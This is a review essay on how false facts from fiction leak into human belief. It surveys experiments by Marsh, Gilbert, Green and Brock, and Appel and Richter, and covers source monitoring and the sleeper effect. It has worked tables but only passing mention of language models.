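# Learning False Facts from Fiction: How Imagined Content Enters Human Belief, and How Language Models Compare

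## What it means for fiction to leak into belief, and how leakage is measured

People who read a novel know that its author made up the characters and most of the events, but they still learn from it, and some of what they learn is false. Suppose a man in a story hopes to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean". A reader who knows the man is fictional may still write "Atlantic" ten minutes later when asked in a quiz to name the largest ocean, which is the Pacific. Psychologists have found this effect many times, mostly with students and short stories. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, include such changes of belief among what a theory of memory has to explain. People generally keep fact and fiction apart, but they sometimes fail to, even when they know they are reading fiction.

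Philosophers of imagination, memory researchers and developmental psychologists have worked on the problem, often with little contact with one another. It now also applies to language models, which train on text that includes a great deal of fiction.

### Quarantine and leakage

Quarantine means keeping what one imagines, pretends or reads as fiction from affecting what one believes and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of a woman who imagines winning the lottery but does not expect to find a million dollars in her bank account. Leakage is any effect that content marked as unreal has on sincere belief, memory, feeling or action.

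A mind that pretends needs some way to keep pretense out of its beliefs. The psychologist Alan Leslie explained why in *Pretense and Representation* (1987). Suppose a small child has a mental symbol that means "cup" because it is linked to the way cups look. If she pretended that a shell was a cup by linking the same symbol to the way shells look, the symbol would from then on cover shells as well as cups, and after enough games it would cover almost anything. She would also lose the ability to play the game, because for her the shell would now be a cup. Leslie called this "representational abuse". Children begin to pretend at about 18 to 24 months, just when they are building up their knowledge of the world, and pretending does not wreck that knowledge. Leslie concluded that the mind must hold pretend representations in a different form from ordinary ones. His argument establishes that a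 barrier exists but leaves room for small leaks, since a child whose idea of a cup shifted only a little could go on playing.

Keeping everything in fiction out of belief would also be undesirable. The general rule in *Taking the unreal seriously*, a paper on the place of fiction in cognitive science, is that factual information, but not fictional information, should update what people know and guide what they do. But a novel contains both. Gander and colleagues point out that it may put invented people in real places and that its events may obey real laws of cause and effect, so each piece of information in it has its own status as fact or fiction. A reader who learns from a sea story how sailors used to navigate benefits from leakage. Even the sentence about the Atlantic is hard to classify. Gander and colleagues define fictional information as information that nobody means to be checked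 against the real world, and a remark about the size of a real ocean hardly fits that definition. It looks more like an ordinary factual error in a story. Leakage is therefore a neutral term, and whether a particular leak is a mistake depends on the information that entered belief.

Fiction can leak into factual belief, memory, feeling and action. Factual belief is the most studied. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, describe an experiment in which people who read a story became more inclined to think that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Fiction leaks into memory when someone recalls a terrorist attack from a spy novel as a real event. Imagined content leaks into feeling when a person who imagines a tiger in the kitchen becomes afraid, and into action when that person then hesitates to go in. One kind of leakage can occur without the others. For example,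 the person hesitating at the kitchen door does not believe there is a tiger inside, and would say so.

It is easier to show that a factual belief is an error than to show that an emotion is. A person who says the Atlantic is the largest ocean is wrong, but fear is neither true nor false, so it takes an argument to show that fear of an imagined tiger is a failure of any kind. This is one reason the most exact measurements of leakage concern factual belief.

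### The standard story experiment

Most of these measurements follow a design that Marsh, Meade and Roediger used in *Learning facts from fiction* (2003). The experimenters start from general-knowledge questions with published norms, meaning that earlier researchers recorded how many people could answer each one. They write three versions of each fact for use in a story. In the accurate version, a character wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. The misleading version replaces the Pacific with the Atlantic, which is wrong but plausible. The neutral version mentions the world's largest ocean without naming it. Every reader sees some facts in each version, and the experimenters rotate the versions across readers so that each fact appears equally often in all three. Otherwise, results might differ between versions only because one had harder facts.

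After the story, readers do an unrelated task, such as putting strings of digits in order for five minutes, to clear the story's sentences from working memory. They then take a general-knowledge test that mixes questions about the planted facts with unrelated filler questions. The researchers tell them to leave a question blank rather than guess if they do not know the answer, since someone guessing might choose the Atlantic just because it is a big ocean.

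A wrong answer that matches the planted falsehood is a story error. A few people give such answers whatever they have read, because they already thought that the Atlantic was the largest ocean, and a raw count of story errors would blame the story for them. The neutral version supplies the correction:

*leakage rate = story errors after the misleading version − story errors after the neutral version*

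The basic design cannot show whether a particular reader already knew the right answer. To find out, Fazio and colleagues had participants answer the general-knowledge questions two weeks before reading the stories, then answer again afterward. *More than true or false* describes this variant.

### A worked example

*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (*Memory and Cognition*, 2023) reports three experiments on whether it matters who tells the story. In the first, 72 students each read two stories with twelve planted facts apiece, four in each version. After each story they took a test of 52 questions, including 28 fillers. The table gives their answers to the questions on planted facts, averaged over both kinds of narrator. The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two.

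| Version of the sentence | Story errors | Correct answers | Blanks and other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 42.3% |

Story errors rose from 4.6% to 36.5%, a leakage rate of about 32 percentage points. The students left about 42% of the questions on planted facts blank, so they were not guessing freely.

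About seven-tenths of the rise in story errors came from questions that students would otherwise have left blank or got wrong in some other way. Between the neutral and the misleading version, blanks and other errors fell by 22.5 points, while correct answers fell by 9.4. Knowing the answer does not seem to have protected students much, though. Correct answers fell by 31% from their neutral level, and blanks and other errors by 35%. These are net changes over the whole group, so they don't show what any one student would have written after the neutral version.

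The accurate sentences raised correct answers by about 21 points over the neutral version, while the misleading ones raised story errors by about 32. A student who had kept everything in the stories out of her general knowledge would have avoided the errors but also missed the gain in correct answers.

### What a warning label is worth

The same experiment allows a second measurement. Each student read one story with a reliable narrator, who was serious and had a good memory, and one with an unreliable narrator, who was careless and forgetful. The narrator's failings act as a label on the content, and one can ask how much of the leakage the label prevents:

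*label discount = 1 − (leakage rate with the label ÷ leakage rate without it)*

A label discount of 0 means the label had no effect, and a discount of 1 means it prevented all leakage. After misleading sentences, students made story errors 40.6% of the time with the reliable narrator and 32.3% with the unreliable one. Subtracting the pooled neutral rate of 4.6% leaves leakage rates of 36.0 and 27.7 percentage points, so the discount is 1 − 27.7/36.0, or about 0.23 (0.25 with a separate neutral rate for each narrator). The leakage rates and the discount are this reference's own calculations. The researchers reported the error percentages and tested the difference between the narrators, which was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = .031).

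The students had noticed the label, rating their trust in the reliable narrators at 4.8 on average on a seven-point scale and in the unreliable ones at 3.6. Yet they still took in more than three-quarters as much false information from the unreliable narrators' stories as from the reliable narrators'. The effect also differed between stories. Students made 13.9 points more story errors with the reliable narrator than with the unreliable one in a story about a medical student, but only 2.8 points more in a story about a sea voyage. The researchers had too little data to analyse the two stories separately, but they suspected that they had varied two different things, because the bad medical student plainly lacked expertise, whereas the unreliable narrator at sea was more of an oddball.

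In their second experiment, they therefore varied only the narrator's expertise. Fifty-two students read a single story after a full-page introduction to its narrator, Wanda. She was described either as knowing her subject and having an excellent memory, or as having made little effort to learn it and being forgetful. Story errors after misleading sentences were 53.4% with the expert Wanda and 39.4% with the inexpert one. This experiment had no neutral version, but the first experiment suggests that the accurate version is nearly equivalent. Using it instead gives a discount of about 0.27.

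The third experiment gave students less chance to work out what the experimenters wanted than the earlier ones, in which they had a pencil and plenty of time. Its 105 students read the story on a screen one line at a time, could not go back, and then judged statements true or false as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They accepted the planted falsehoods 70.9% of the time when the narrator was credible and 57.6% when she was not. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from open questions that students could leave blank. Students choosing between two keys could guess, so they also accepted 42% of false statements about matters that the story never mentioned. The direction of the effect was the same in all three experiments, and the narrator's credibility never changed how well students did on the facts that the story gave correctly.

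Both sorts of narrator in these experiments were fictional, so comparing them does not measure how much readers discount a text for being fiction. To measure that, experimenters have to give two groups the same text and tell only one of them that it is invented. Liao and Gendler cite research in which a narrative changed readers' beliefs equally whether it was presented as the script of a television drama or the transcript of a news broadcast. This suggests that labeling a text as fiction barely reduces its effect on belief, at least when the material is realistic.

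### Five explanations

Readers tested a few minutes after finishing a story may give an answer because it is fresh in their minds, rather than because they have a settled belief in it. The researchers also could not tell from the percentages when the narrator's credibility made a difference. Students who thought Wanda a poor authority may have doubted her false facts as they stored them. Or they may have stored them as readily as facts from a credible narrator, then rejected some when the question came up and they remembered who had told them.

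There are several main explanations of leakage. The first is that people accept a claim as they understand it, and rejecting it takes further effort. Many memory researchers think instead that readers remember the fact but forget where it came from. Imagining something may also affect people in some of the ways that experiencing it would. *Imaginative contagion* (Gendler, 2006) collects cases where merely imagining something has effects that one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. A more forgiving view is that leakage is a side effect of a sensible habit of trusting stories, since they contain a good deal of truth and readers who trusted none of it would learn less. Some theorists also hold that people mostly keep fiction separate from belief without much trouble, and that leaks are exceptions.

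## First view: to understand a claim is to accept it at first

One explanation for a student writing "Atlantic" is that she believed the sentence as she read it and never rejected it. On this view, people cannot understand a claim without accepting it, at least for a moment. Rejecting it comes later and takes effort, so anything that interferes with that effort can leave the reader with a false belief. Knowing that a text is fiction protects readers only if they use that knowledge to reject what they have already accepted.

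### Two models of belief

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain this view by contrasting ideas they credit to René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. For Descartes, the mind first represents a claim without taking a position on it, then judges it true or false, whereas for Spinoza, understanding a claim already includes accepting it. On Spinoza's account, a person has to take a further step only if they find the claim false and need to mark it as false.

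They illustrate the difference with a library that owns a small amount of fiction. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else (the Cartesian system), or save effort by tagging only the novels (the Spinozan system). Both systems work once the librarian has dealt with every book. But if someone adds a new novel without a tag, the Cartesian librarian can tell that nobody has checked it, while in the Spinozan library it looks like nonfiction.

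Tagging only the novels saves work if most books are nonfiction, and marking only false claims would save work in the same way, since most of what people hear is probably true. Gilbert and colleagues also compare understanding a sentence to seeing. A driver who sees oil on a desert road believes it is there before realizing it is a mirage, and a mind that evolved to trust its eyes might treat sentences the same way. Earlier research had found that people confirm true sentences faster than they reject false ones, as one would expect if rejection takes an extra step.

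Both models predict the same answer from people who have time to finish thinking, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted their participants. If acceptance comes first, interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones, but not the reverse. Descartes's model does not predict this asymmetry.

### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students saw statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" on a screen. They thought they were learning Hopi, but the experimenters had made up the words so that nobody could judge a statement from prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a final test, they classified each statement as true, false, seen without a label, or never seen.

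| Answer in the final test | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False statement, remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| True statement, remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statement, remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption damaged memory for false statements but not for true ones. A habit of answering "true" when in doubt doesn't explain this, because students called 8% of the statements they had never seen false and only 3% true. But each student saw only two interrupted false statements. The asymmetry in correct answers was significant (p = .028), while the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of significance (p = .067).

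The second experiment is closer to reading fiction because it sometimes warned participants in advance that what they would see was false, and readers usually know that a novel is fiction before they open it. Women watched videos of smiling men, and a word on the screen said whether each man's happiness was real or feigned. Interruption cut correct answers about feigned smiles from 65% to 35% and had no significant effect on answers about real ones. It made no difference whether the word came before or after the face. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot choose to store something as false from the start, even when they know it is false. The evidence for this is limited, because the experiment had only 18 participants and each saw just one interrupted false face with an advance warning.

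The third experiment had no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, which had white fur. They then saw new statements about glarks and either judged them or read them as fast as possible. About ten seconds later they judged the same statements. Speed-reading a false statement first lowered correct rejections from 83.1% to 75.5%, whereas judging it first raised them. Gilbert and colleagues took this to mean that exposure does harm only when people have no chance to assess what they read. However, students who had just judged a statement could repeat their answer, which would hide any effect of familiarity.

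In the best-known demonstration, published three years later in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) asked people to sentence criminals. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe it, participants read two reports of robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one robbery worse, for example by giving the robber a gun, and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the number 5 among digits moving across the screen.

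*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports the prison terms that participants recommended. Participants who had no other task recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. They also remembered more of the false statements as true, but their memory for true statements was no worse. The false statements affected these participants' decisions even though every one was clearly labeled as false and the participants had good reason to heed the labels.

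### Objections

A student who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false learns almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov made this point in *Believe It or Not* (2005). They used some statements that are informative when false. For example, if it is false that a person owns a television, that is an unusual fact about him. Interruption did not make people misremember these statements as true. Gilbert's students may therefore have misremembered false statements as true because learning that they were false gave the students so little to remember.

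Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested the tagging system in *Spinoza's Error* (2013). Their participants read trivia from one source that was always right, one that was always wrong and one that was right half the time. Knowing in advance how reliable each source was improved participants' memory for the sources of true and false statements about equally. It did not improve their memory for the source of statements from the mixed source. This suggests that people tag truths as well as falsehoods, as in the Cartesian library.

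Chris Street and Daniel Richardson, in *Descartes versus Spinoza* (2015), objected to making people choose between "true" and "false", because someone with no opinion still has to answer and may naturally guess "true". When participants could say they were unsure, they leaned less toward "true". The objection is fair for the experiment with the smiling men, which offered only two answers, but has less force for the Hopi experiment, where students had other buttons to press.

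The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defended the Spinozan model in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014). He argues that people acquire beliefs automatically and can have beliefs they are unaware of, so a person may store a claim as true while sincerely denying it. If so, answering "unsure" does not prove that someone has withheld belief. This defence also makes the model harder to test, because what people say they believe becomes weak evidence for or against it.

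A more serious problem is that distraction does not always increase the effect of false statements. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) repeated the crime-report experiment in French. In the first version, 74 students listened to a man and a woman reading the reports, knowing that one speaker's statements were all true and the other's all false. Half also had to count forms of the verb *avoir*. Both groups judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime worse, and both mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. Distraction worsened their memory overall but did not increase the effect of the false statements on their judgments.

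Pantazi and colleagues found the same result in a second version, which used colored text and followed the original closely. This version had only 43 participants, and the distracted ones responded correctly to 18% of the digit displays, so it is hard to tell how the task affected them. The first version is better evidence because its distracted listeners caught more than 70% of the verbs.

These results suggest that leakage is a bigger problem than Gilbert thought, because full attention did not protect people from statements they knew to be false. They also weaken his explanation that acceptance comes first, which was based mainly on the finding that interruption impaired only the rejection of false claims. If attentive people make the same mistakes, they may have judged each statement correctly as they heard it and later forgotten which speaker it came from.

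### Beliefs that follow from a false claim

It is also possible that people in such experiments never acquire a false belief. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Many psychologists attribute this effect to fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process and the ease feels like a sign of truth. Someone could therefore give a statement a higher rating without having believed it before being asked to rate it.

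Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, found a way to separate belief from familiarity. A person who believes something should draw conclusions from it. One of their false statements was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Anyone who believes this should be less inclined to accept the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity with the first statement could hardly make the second feel less true.

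The researchers wrote 24 such pairs. In half of them the false statement contradicted a true one, and in the rest it implied another falsehood. In the first experiment, most participants saw some of the false statements in a true/false quiz, where they had no reason to trust them. These participants later shifted their ratings of the related statements in the direction the false ones implied. The shift was 0.17 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.02 to 0.34), compared with about 0.35 for a smaller group who had been told the statements were facts. Dividing the first shift by the second gives a label discount of roughly 0.5 for the quiz format, though both estimates are imprecise and come from slightly different models.

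Participants in the quiz had called about 72% of the statements true, and they might have wanted their later answers to be consistent with those judgments. In the second experiment, 286 people instead rated how interesting the statements were, knowing that some were false. The effect was larger, at 0.38. Mikell and Powell found it again in a third experiment, in which they kept reminding 475 people that the statements could be false.

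This is good evidence that people can come to believe a claim even when the setting gives them no reason to accept it. It doesn't show that people accept claims before judging them, because they would give the same answers if they considered the statement about astronauts, wrongly decided it was probably true, and then reasoned from it.

### Disbelief as something readers construct

The psychologist Richard Gerrig applied the idea to fiction. He thinks readers start out believing what a story tells them and must make an effort to disbelieve it, which reverses the common view, taken from Coleridge, that readers willingly suspend their disbelief. In 1991, he and Deborah Prentice reported that readers absorb false claims from stories. Gerrig and Rapp later argued in *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact* that rejecting such information takes deliberate effort.

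If that is right, readers should resist a story better when something prompts them to make the effort. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students stories that contained weak, unsupported assertions and were set at either the students' own school or another one. They expected a familiar setting to make readers think harder about the story. Only the story set at the other school significantly affected students' beliefs.

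The assertions had equally little support in both stories, so the students could reject them but did so only when they knew the setting. This supports Gerrig's claim that disbelief takes effort. Like the work on implications, though, it does not show whether the students in the other group believed the assertions immediately or first read them without judging them and believed them later.

### Transportation

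Gerrig also compared a reader to a traveler who leaves the real world for the world of the story, loses touch with some of what she knew at home, and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a questionnaire based on this metaphor. They defined transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all directed at its events. The 15 items cover, for example, whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

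Building on Gilbert, Green and Brock reasoned that if disbelieving takes effort, readers caught up in a story, or "transported", will be less willing or able to do it. They also suggested that transportation might change beliefs by making a story feel like real experience, or by making readers care about characters and so take on their views.

In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a story adapted from a nonfiction book, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. A reader might conclude that malls are dangerous or that such patients need more supervision, though the story contains no argument for either. Across these experiments, students who were more transported held beliefs closer to those the story implied. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping, so Green and Brock asked another 50 students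 for their views weeks before they read it. Those earlier views did not predict who would be transported.

In the second experiment, students also went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The less transported readers circled 10.5 passages on average, and the more transported ones circled 4.1. This fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but noticing passages that seem false may also keep readers from becoming absorbed.

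To test whether transportation changes beliefs or beliefs change transportation, experimenters have to vary how transported people are, which proved difficult. Green and Brock asked some students to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, but several got caught up in the story's murder and forgot to. The method worked in their fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a starving boy and his dog adrift on the ice. Searching for hard words lowered transportation from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, students who read normally scored 4.86, those searching for words scored 4.65, and those who had not read the story scored 4.50. The search removed more than half of a fairly small effect. Searchers also remembered the story slightly less well, and when Green and Brock controlled for scores on a recognition test,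 the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = .10).

Labeling the story fact or fiction made no reliable difference to transportation or beliefs. In the third experiment, some students even read that the murder was a doctor's dream. About a third of the students in that experiment misremembered what kind of text they had read, which might explain why the labels had no effect. But in the fourth experiment, the label still had no effect, although students had to confirm it before they started and nearly all remembered it.

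Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Empowering Stories* that there had long been little evidence that transportation causes belief change. They manipulated transportation in an experiment and found that it affected how much a story with a strong heroine raised readers' sense of control over their lives. Researchers have also revised the idea that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe attention as rising and falling during a story, and cite a study in which people who were more transported thought more about themselves and the real world. Losing touch with contrary facts therefore seems unlikely to fully explain why transported readers change their beliefs.

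### Distraction, absorption and warnings

The two parts of this view make opposite predictions about distraction. If readers accept claims first and need effort to reject them, distracting them should produce more story errors, provided they still understand what they read. But if stories change beliefs by absorbing people, distraction should weaken the effect, as searching for hard words did. Green and Brock suggested that mental load might interfere with transportation.

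Each prediction could be right about a different kind of belief. A tone that sounds just after a sentence about the Atlantic might stop a reader from rejecting that sentence. A task that lasts for the whole story might keep the reader from caring about the girl in the mall, and so from concluding that malls are dangerous. An experimenter could test this by measuring both kinds of belief after the same story.

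On this view, readers who are absorbed in a story should come to believe more of its false claims, especially when they know enough to object but are too engrossed to do so. A warning gives readers a reason to reject a claim, but they still have to reject it themselves. Warnings should therefore help people who have time and attention to spare, do little for people who are distracted, and work no better before a claim than immediately after it. The students who read the careless narrators' stories had plenty of time, yet knowing about the narrators' failings protected them only modestly.

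## Second view: the fact is remembered and its source is lost

The listeners in Pantazi's experiment may have remembered false statements but forgotten which speaker made them. Many memory researchers give the same explanation for the false facts people learn from fiction. A reader stores the sentence about the Atlantic, but when a quiz question brings it to mind, she doesn't connect it with the story. On this view, the mistake happens mainly when she recalls the fact, whereas Gilbert thought it happened during reading.

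### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring means judging where a remembered item came from, such as a novel, a newspaper or one's own imagination. The main theory of it comes from Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. Their paper *Source Monitoring* (1993) argued that memories don't reliably record their origin, so people have to infer it from what a memory is like. Suppose a man wonders whether he locked the front door or only thought about locking it. If he can recall the feel of the key and the neighbor's dog barking, he probably locked it, because memories of real events tend to contain more perceptual and emotional detail. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

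People usually make these judgments quickly and without noticing. They can also reason about them, for example by deciding that a tale about a dragon can't have come from a newspaper, or by remembering the armchair where they read it. Either method can fail, and the sentence about the Atlantic is hard for both because a dry fact from a novel leaves much the same kind of memory as one from a geography lesson.

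Losing the source of a fact can do harm because people have no reason to distrust a fact just because they can't trace it. Few people can say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. They judge that they know it partly because the answer comes to mind at once. This is normally a good guide, since people retrieve familiar facts faster than obscure ones, but an answer also comes to mind quickly if they read it ten minutes ago. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (1993), Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed that people who had read a list of possible answers before a general-knowledge test gave those answers more often, faster and with more confidence, even when those answers were wrong.

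A story might therefore affect people's answers even if they barely remembered reading it. Marsh, Balota and Roediger gave stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory for recent events. Reading relatively well-known facts in the stories helped every group answer general-knowledge questions correctly.

Ease of recall could also explain why knowing the right answer gives so little protection. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues tested people's knowledge before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb." Readers repeated such errors even on questions they had first answered correctly and with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not. Readers who had known the answer presumably still had Edison in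 memory, but they had seen Franklin's name more recently, so it may have come to mind more easily.

### Readers who remembered the source

If people repeat errors from stories because they have forgotten that the errors came from a story, they should not be able to say where their answers came from. Marsh, Meade and Roediger tested this in the three experiments that introduced the standard design. Repeated reading increased the stories' effect on people's answers, but the readers knew they were using the stories to answer the questions.

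Reading a fact in a story made people more likely to say they had known it before the experiment. This was true even of false answers that people rarely give without reading the story, so few readers can really have believed them beforehand.

This result rules out a pure source-loss account, at least for tests taken soon after reading. Readers could still report that the claim came from the story, but they also wrongly believed they had known it beforehand. They could believe both because novels often mention things that readers already know. Someone who remembers that the story called the Atlantic the largest ocean still has to decide whether she knew that already, and she may decide by how easily the answer comes to mind. It comes easily because of the story, but she takes this as a sign of long-standing knowledge.

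Some readers may instead have reasoned backward from their own answers. The experimenters had told them not to guess, so a reader who had written "Atlantic" might conclude that she must have known it. In either case, reminding her that the sentence came from a story would not correct her, because she would think the story had merely repeated something true.

The way researchers ask about sources can hide this mistake. Houts (2021) adapted the same stories in *Facts from Fiction* and asked people whether they had known each answer before reading or had learned it from the story, so a reader who believed both would have had to choose one.

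In the remaining version of this view, readers remember the source but fail to use that memory. They could say that an answer came from a story if someone asked, but a quiz question about oceans requires only the name of an ocean. The error still occurs at recall, as the view holds, and this version can explain why errors appear within minutes of reading, before readers have had time to forget the story.

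This view also makes a different prediction from transportation theory. Under transportation theory, errors spread because absorbed readers stop objecting, so a gripping story should teach more errors than a dull text. If errors spread because a detail is easy to recall, learning should instead depend on how well people store the detail, and a reader following a plot may pay little attention to the size of an ocean. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* compared coherent stories with lists of sentences. People learned more errors from the lists, although the stories were more engaging. For isolated facts, then, memory for detail seems to matter more than absorption. This result doesn't show whether the same is true of broader beliefs that depend on the plot, such as whether malls are dangerous.

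### Conclusions that no sentence stated

Readers also form false beliefs that are never stated in the story. Suppose a story mentions that a woman grew up in the capital of Australia, and several pages later she describes her childhood in Sydney. A reader who puts these together will conclude that Sydney is the capital, when it is actually Canberra. For *Inferring Facts from Fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) wrote stories containing pairs of references that readers could combine in this way, then tested readers on the conclusions.

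Readers drew and retained both true and false conclusions. It made no difference whether the two references were in consecutive sentences or many sentences apart. So readers do more than repeat a phrase they still have in mind, and correcting the individual sentences of a story might leave some of its effects in place.

Conclusions like these are especially hard to trace. The reader worked out for herself that Sydney is the capital, so no sentence in the story is the source of that belief. If she later tries to recall where it came from, she may find only a trace of her own reasoning, as she would for many things she really knows.

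### The sleeper effect

If people lose track of sources faster than they forget facts, a message they first discounted should gain influence over time. Psychologists call this delayed increase the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces it to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

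Hovland's first explanation was that the soldiers had forgotten who made the film. To test this, his group gave people messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources' messages lost influence over time, while the others kept theirs or gained a little. But people could still name the untrustworthy sources when tested later. In 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed dissociation instead, in which people remember the source but no longer think of it when the topic comes up. Marsh's readers had much the same problem half a century later, but almost immediately.

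A discounting cue is anything that leads people to distrust a message, such as an untrustworthy source. Researchers distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, a message seen with a discounting cue gains influence over time. For example, people who saw the message with the cue might first support a policy at 4 on a ten-point scale and later at 5, while people who never saw the message stay at 4. In a relative sleeper effect, the discounted message doesn't have to gain influence, only to lose less of it than a trusted message does. This would happen if people who saw the cue started at 5 and stayed there, while people who heard the message from a trusted source fell from 7 to 6.

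The absolute effect was hard to produce. A 1973 review called it so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. Anthony Pratkanis and his colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the discounting cue came after the message. They suggested that the message and the cue have opposite effects, and that the effect of whichever comes later fades sooner.

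Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available studies and found that discounted messages gained influence over time if both the arguments and the cue made a strong initial impression. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they received the cue after the message. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) likewise describe the effect as reliable only in certain circumstances.

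Fiction seldom meets these conditions. Readers normally know that a book is a novel before they open it, and they don't read it to evaluate its claims about oceans. The fiction label also seems to reduce belief very little, as Green and Brock found, so forgetting it would raise belief very little. The unreliable narrators leave room for only a small sleeper effect. If students completely forgot the narrators' failings and remembered everything else, their leakage rate would rise by only about 8 percentage points.

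### A test after two weeks

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, nevertheless looked for an absolute sleeper effect in fiction. They recruited 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about the kidnapping of a student, in which the characters made eight true and eight false claims about the real world, for example that exercise strengthens the heart (true) or weakens it (false). The other 23 read part of an unrelated novel. Half the participants then rated statements about these topics on nine-point scales, and the other half did so about two weeks later. All of them also rated how certain they were.

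The table shows how much readers of the kidnapping story differed from readers of the unrelated novel. A negative number for agreement means the kidnapping story's readers accepted the truth less.

| | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after true claims | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Agreement with the truth, after false claims | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Certainty, after true claims | +0.38 | +0.12 |
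| Certainty, after false claims | −0.21 | −0.05 |

Appel and Richter measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings that the effect accounts for. The difference between true and false claims had an effect size of .07 immediately and .28 after two weeks. The widening was statistically significant (p < .05), with an effect size of .08. They concluded that the influence of the false claims had grown and called the result a marked absolute sleeper effect.

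The experiment is only suggestive evidence that false beliefs from fiction get stronger over time. The gap between true and false claims grew by 0.42 points, but about a third of this came from readers agreeing more with the true claims. An absolute sleeper effect requires the false claims to gain influence, and their effect grew by only 0.27 points. The immediate and delayed ratings came from different people, 29 in each group, and a difference of this size, about 1.5 times its standard error, could easily arise by chance. The experiment is good evidence that false beliefs from fiction can last for two weeks, since the delayed group differed clearly from the people who had read the unrelated novel.

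The results on certainty have a similar problem. Appel and Richter thought that false claims at first made readers less sure of their beliefs, but that after two weeks readers held their altered beliefs with normal confidence. This would matter because people are more likely to act on beliefs they are sure of. The averages fit this account, but the test of whether the pattern changed over time was not significant (p = .32).

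Appel and Richter also acknowledged that knowing the story was fiction may not have acted as a discounting cue. They proposed reminding readers of the source just before the test, which should remove a sleeper effect if dissociation causes it. Such a reminder would have little effect on readers who thought they had always known the false fact, so it would also help to ask readers what they believed they had known before reading the story.

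Later research has not settled whether the influence of fiction grows over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages, such as brochures, both immediately and after a delay. Stories had more influence on attitudes and intentions at both times, but their effect on beliefs did not differ from that of other messages. This counts against the idea that stories are especially good at implanting lasting factual beliefs, but it does not directly test Appel and Richter's result, because the analysis left out studies whose comparison group had read an unrelated story.

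Marsh, Meade and Roediger tested some of their readers again after a week and found that the stories had the most effect on questions readers had already answered in the first session. Answering a question seems to have preserved the planted fact, while other planted facts faded. This can be consistent with a sleeper effect because the two studies measured different things. To make a story error, a reader has to recall the word "Atlantic", while a vague impression that exercise might not be good for the heart is enough to change someone's rating of whether it is. Over time people forget the fact as well as its source, so leakage should grow only when they remember the fact for longer than the source.

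### Why most fiction stays separate

If memories have no tags, we need to explain why people so rarely confuse fiction with fact. Readers of Harry Potter don't try to visit Hogwarts, even years after they have forgotten most of the plot. The obvious explanation is that they remember Hogwarts comes from a novel. Gander and colleagues note that earlier research on learning from fiction, including Marsh's, relied on source monitoring to explain how people tell fiction from fact.

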